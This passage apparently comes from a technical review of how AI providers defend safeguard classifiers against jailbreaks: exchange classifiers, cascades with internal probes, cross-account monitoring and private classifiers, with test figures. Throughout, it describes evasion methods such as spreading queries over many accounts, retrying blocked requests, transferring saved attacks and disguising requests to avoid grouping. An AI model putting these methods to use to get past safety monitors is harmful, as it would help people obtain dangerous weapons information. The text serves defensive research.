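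A delay could replace the extra computing. *Mirage* (2026) proposes this for a different leak, in which a fast response reveals that a server has recently processed the same text. The server still reuses its stored work but delays the response so that its timing looks like that of a fresh computation. A safeguard pipeline could block a request early and wait before replying. The delays would have to vary as the timing of real refusals does, because a constant delay would identify the blocked requests.

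A block by the output classifier is harder to hide. If a service shows each answer while the model is writing it, an answer that breaks off halfway must have got past the input classifier and the model. To hide this, the service has to hold back every answer until it is complete. At 50 tokens per second, users would wait 20 seconds for a 1,000-token answer instead of seeing the first words almost immediately. The service could avoid this delay by continuing to stream and hiding only the difference between an input block and a refusal by the model. The attacker would then need about 10,100 tries in the search problem, as with the partial attribution considered earlier.

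Uniform refusals also give honest users less information. A chemist with a harmless question cannot tell whether to reword it or complain about a faulty filter. A reference number on every refusal would let support staff look up the cause, but most people would probably give up rather than contact support.

None of this affects a transfer attack, because the attacker doesn't need to know which layer refused. Attackers can also sometimes work out the layer by elimination. If a fixed jailbreak nearly always gets past the model, any refusal probably came from a classifier. Davies and colleagues used a jailbreak of this kind on Claude, so uniform refusals would probably have done little to stop them.

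### Judging the request and answer together

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from February 2025, judged requests and answers separately. On a fixed set of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, they cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, according to *Constitutional Classifiers*. In the public challenge, where participants could adapt their attacks, one of them found a universal jailbreak within days.

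Cunningham and colleagues later identified two kinds of attack that exploited the separation. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through harmless text, where the input classifier missed it. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the request. The disguises also made the model less useful. On a test of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

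An exchange classifier makes both tricks harder. It checks the request, then keeps checking the request and the unfinished answer together as the model writes. Cunningham and colleagues compared this design with separate classifiers, then built two versions that need less compute. Testers competing for rewards tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got more than five of the eight answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

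| System | Computing, compared with separate classifiers | High-risk jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with internal probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier roughly halved the rate of high-risk jailbreaks compared with the separate classifiers. It needed 50% more computing because a larger model read the answers. Four jailbreaks got all eight questions answered under the separate classifiers, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one did so under the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

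These counts are small. If the two systems were equally strong, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the exchange classifier's favour about a quarter of the time. Pooling the three newer systems gives stronger evidence. Testers found 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts against them, and chance would produce a result that favourable only about 4% of the time. This comparison is still rough, because the systems guarded different Claude models, the questions changed partway through, and one tester's attempts are not independent of each other.

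### Cascades, probes and what testers found

In the two-stage cascade, a small classifier screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a larger one. Because the small classifier never refuses an exchange itself, it can use a much lower threshold for flagging than a classifier that blocks. The cascade needed 5.4 times less computing than the single exchange classifier, although a factor of three came from using a newer second-stage model. The first stage still accounted for about 77% of the cascade's computing.

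Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the first stage with a probe that reads the model's internal activity. The model computes this activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no computing. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block. Anthropic puts the total extra computing at about 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

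A cascade has a weakness that a single classifier lacks. The larger classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe sends to it, so an attacker who gets past the probe also avoids the larger classifier. The developer can reduce this risk by making the probe send more exchanges, but this takes more computing.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting on 1 December 2025. Anthropic describes it as an 87% fall from the first version's 0.38%. But the separate classifiers in the new comparison refused only 0.073%, so about nine tenths of that fall did not come from judging the request and answer together. The final system also refused slightly more than the cascade without a probe. The new design benefited honest users mainly by lowering the cost.

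Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk jailbreak, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak that got all eight questions answered in at least half the usual detail. This is encouraging but doesn't show that universal jailbreaks became rarer, because at the rate found under the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce about one universal jailbreak on average, and none about a third of the time.

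Testers in the reward programme found no jailbreak of the two-stage cascade that got all eight questions answered in detail similar to an unguarded model's. However, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Davies and colleagues attacked the classifiers that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 27 November 2025, four days before the trial of the new system began, so their automated attack doesn't establish how strong the final system is. An exchange classifier prevents an attacker from disguising the request and the answer separately, but the attacker can still search for a disguise that works on both. The classifier also judges one conversation at a time, so it can't detect that someone has sent thousands of similar requests in others.

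### Monitoring across queries

Repetition is the most obvious sign of an adaptive search. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for near-duplicates of requests the system has already refused. Davies and colleagues also conclude that defenders need to monitor batches of queries, because their attack was hard to stop within a single interaction.

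The simplest monitor counts flags per account. OpenAI describes a system of this kind in several documents. *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated tools that analyse content and behaviour, followed by an assessment of flagged accounts. For biological misuse, *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* adds human reviewers, account suspensions and, in the worst cases, reports to the police.

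According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company also trained the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. This undermines a staged attack in a second way, because the model becomes stricter while the attacker is still working on it. But legitimate researchers whose work looks suspicious lose access to answers that other users get.

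An attacker can avoid per-account limits by using many accounts. If a service bans an account after ten flags, an attacker can spread 5,000 flagged queries evenly over 1,000 accounts, so that each gets five flags and no account is banned. A monitor that compares requests across accounts could still detect 5,000 similar flagged requests.

*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that groups requests by meaning without using account data. Once a group has five members, a second model reads a sample and decides whether it looks like an attack. If it does, the monitor blocks every later request in that group. The researchers tried to elicit 35 harmful behaviours and let the attacker see only whether each request got through.

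| Attack | Each request judged alone | With the monitor | Attack redesigned to avoid grouping | Attack redesigned to make the group look harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 77% | 0% | 97% | 100% |
| PAIR | 80% | 9% | 100% | 100% |

The monitor stopped the original attacks by blocking everything they sent once it had identified their group. The redesigned attacks did better against the monitor than the originals had without it, probably because the changes also helped them get past the ordinary classifier.

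The monitor also blocked 3.5% of harmless traffic, ten times the 0.35% that the ordinary classifier blocked. An attacker could make this worse by getting the monitor to block groups that contained ordinary requests. With 250 queries, about 0.1% of traffic, the researchers raised the false refusal rate by another 5.2 percentage points. Sharing memory across users therefore gives attackers a way to get other users' harmless requests blocked, which a classifier without memory doesn't.

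Sabolić and colleagues counted a success when the classifiers let a harmful request through, whether or not a model would have answered it. They built the monitor from general-purpose models with written instructions, so classifiers trained for the task might do better. The tests of attack success contained no ordinary traffic, so they did not measure how well the monitor can find an attack among many harmless requests.

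Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, studied that problem in cyberattacks where one AI agent splits a task among others so that each account's activity looks innocent. Their monitor, which Sabolić and colleagues adapted, gives each conversation a suspicion score, groups related conversations across accounts, and calls a second model when enough moderately suspicious ones accumulate.

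With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 81–87% of attacks and refused 2.4–3.1% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 75% at a similar refusal rate. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 66% and the standard monitor 55%, with 1.5% of harmless conversations refused. The ratio is probably far higher on a large commercial service, where refusing 1.5% of a million harmless conversations would mean 15,000 wrongful refusals. The delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic because the second model seldom ran.

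Six testers who fully understood how the monitor worked then spent two months attacking successive versions of it. Brown and colleagues had designed it for split-up attacks, but it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers kept reusing variants of the same attack under new accounts. The testers also found that changing names and vocabulary could spread an attack over several groups and delay its detection, so the researchers changed the monitor to compare each request with several related groups.

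### When requests have nothing visible in common

Grouping is harder when an attacker splits a harmful task into parts that are harmless on their own. No single request needs a jailbreak, and *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that detectors miss this kind of misuse when they check one prompt at a time.

In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to recognise requests that are parts of the same harmful goal, even when the requests cover different subjects. It uses no account data and adds little delay because it runs while the model is processing the request. It detected more than 76% of harmful goals that were not in its training data, with a false-alarm rate under 0.2%, and limited simulated adaptive attacks to an 18% success rate.

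*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same lead researcher, is much less optimistic. It assumes that the attacker can use accounts that the service cannot connect, and that honest users ask for the same pieces of information. The service can treat such requests from new accounts with suspicion if honest users mostly have long-standing accounts, but if they also arrive through new accounts, it has to treat attackers and honest users alike.

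Retries then remove most of the remaining protection. Suppose a task needs four requests and the monitor blocks 1% of them, the same share as for honest users. If the blocks are independent, all four get through with probability $0.99^4$, or 96%. With one retry for each request, the chance rises to

$$(1-0.01^2)^4 \approx 99.96\%.$$

Sun, Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. At any fixed low rate of false blocks, the attacker's chance of success approaches 100% as the number of retries grows, even against an ideal monitor.

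The study also tested ten monitoring policies on 91 tasks, with false blocks capped at 1% of honest requests for the same information and 0.5% of unrelated requests. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many honest users. An attacker who learned from pass-or-block responses succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one using a fixed approach. The study suggests remedies outside the classifier, such as linking identities more reliably or making new accounts costly. Both would reduce privacy or access for everyone.

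The result applies less directly to a jailbreak search, because blocked variants of an openly harmful request don't resemble what honest users send, so a monitor can more easily tell them apart. But the redesigned attacks against Sabolić and colleagues' monitor avoided this by making their requests resemble harmless ones.

A transfer attack gives any monitor fewer failed attempts to detect, since most of the failures happen on the attacker's own computers. McKenzie and colleagues expect monitoring to be less likely to catch their transfer attack, which sent 40 queries per request. The monitor with memory might still catch it, since that monitor also stopped Best-of-N, and 40 paraphrases of one question might well form a group of five.

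An attack that works within a few tries has a much better chance of avoiding review. If each saved attack works 15% of the time, as in the earlier transfers to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the results are independent, four attempts give a 48% chance of at least one success. Four attempts would not yet give the monitor a group large enough to review.

### Private classifiers and rapid updates

A developer can make attacks harder to transfer by limiting attackers' access to classifiers similar to its own. McKenzie and colleagues recommend keeping a pipeline's classifiers and close variants of them private. A company following this advice would not release the same classifier as an open model or sell access to it as a separate moderation service. The researchers also suggest training classifiers on private data, or building them from an unpublished model, so that they differ more from anything an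 attacker can obtain.

The reasoning fits the evidence that transfer rates depend heavily on the stand-in, but nobody seems to have measured how much privacy protects a full pipeline. One result suggests it may not help much. Sabolić and colleagues gave the attacker a different model from the one the monitor used to group requests, and the attack designed to avoid grouping still succeeded at least 89% of the time, compared with 97% when the models were the same. Different models may group text by meaning in similar ways, so the attack's success rate could fall further against a specialised classifier.

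Keeping a classifier private also has drawbacks for safety, because outside researchers can't examine it and smaller developers can't use it. Privacy offers no protection against an attacker who searches for a jailbreak by querying the target directly.

Scoring an answer while the model writes it could matter more against some transfer attacks. McKenzie and colleagues expect their attack to fail against an output classifier that does this, because they could not get the necessary form of the attack to transfer. A developer who holds back each answer until it is complete, to hide which layer blocked a request, can still score the text this way. But if partial answers reach the user before a block, they may be harmful, and an attacker could try to combine several.

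Even a private classifier gets out of date. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) cites evidence that detectors can become substantially worse as jailbreak methods change. Anthropic generates training data for its classifiers from a written list of allowed and forbidden content, which it can extend when a new attack appears. During the public challenge in 2025, it deliberately left the classifiers unchanged. It said that in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and update the classifiers if it found a weakness.

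An update helps most against saved attacks, which may stop working immediately. An attacker who is still searching loses less, because they only need to replace the part aimed at the updated layer. The developer has to produce new data, retrain the classifier and check that it hasn't started blocking more harmless requests. The developer should also check that old attacks still fail, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing.

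The developer also has to learn of an attack before responding to it. A search that raises thousands of flags warns the developer and supplies examples for training, but a transfer attack that succeeds on its third query may do neither. Developers therefore depend on outside testers to report such attacks.

### Countermeasures by type of attack

Where the table gives no figure, the entry rests on how the attack works and not on a direct test.

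| Countermeasure | Non-adaptive repetition | Feedback-adaptive and staged attacks | Transfer attacks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the blocking layer | No effect | Slows staged attacks; little effect if pass or block is enough | No effect | Slower refusals, complete answers held back, less explanation |
| Exchange classifier, cascade and probe | Blocks more disguised requests and answers | High-risk jailbreaks in human testing fell from 13 in 695,000 attempts to 1 in 198,000 | Helps if the attack relied on separate checks | About 1% extra computing; 0.05% of ordinary traffic refused |
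| Count flags per account | Catches long runs | Catches searches on few accounts | Often misses attacks with few queries | Wrongly restricted users |
| Compare requests across accounts | Stopped Best-of-N in one test | Cut success from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%; redesigned attacks reached 97–100% | Misses attacks that work within a few tries | 3.5% of harmless traffic blocked in one test; attackers can raise this |
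| Keep classifiers private | No effect | No effect on searches run on the target | Worse stand-ins; size of effect unknown | Less outside testing |
| Update after an attack | Stops known attacks | Forces the attacker to redo part of the search | Can break saved attacks | Retraining and new tests for false refusals |
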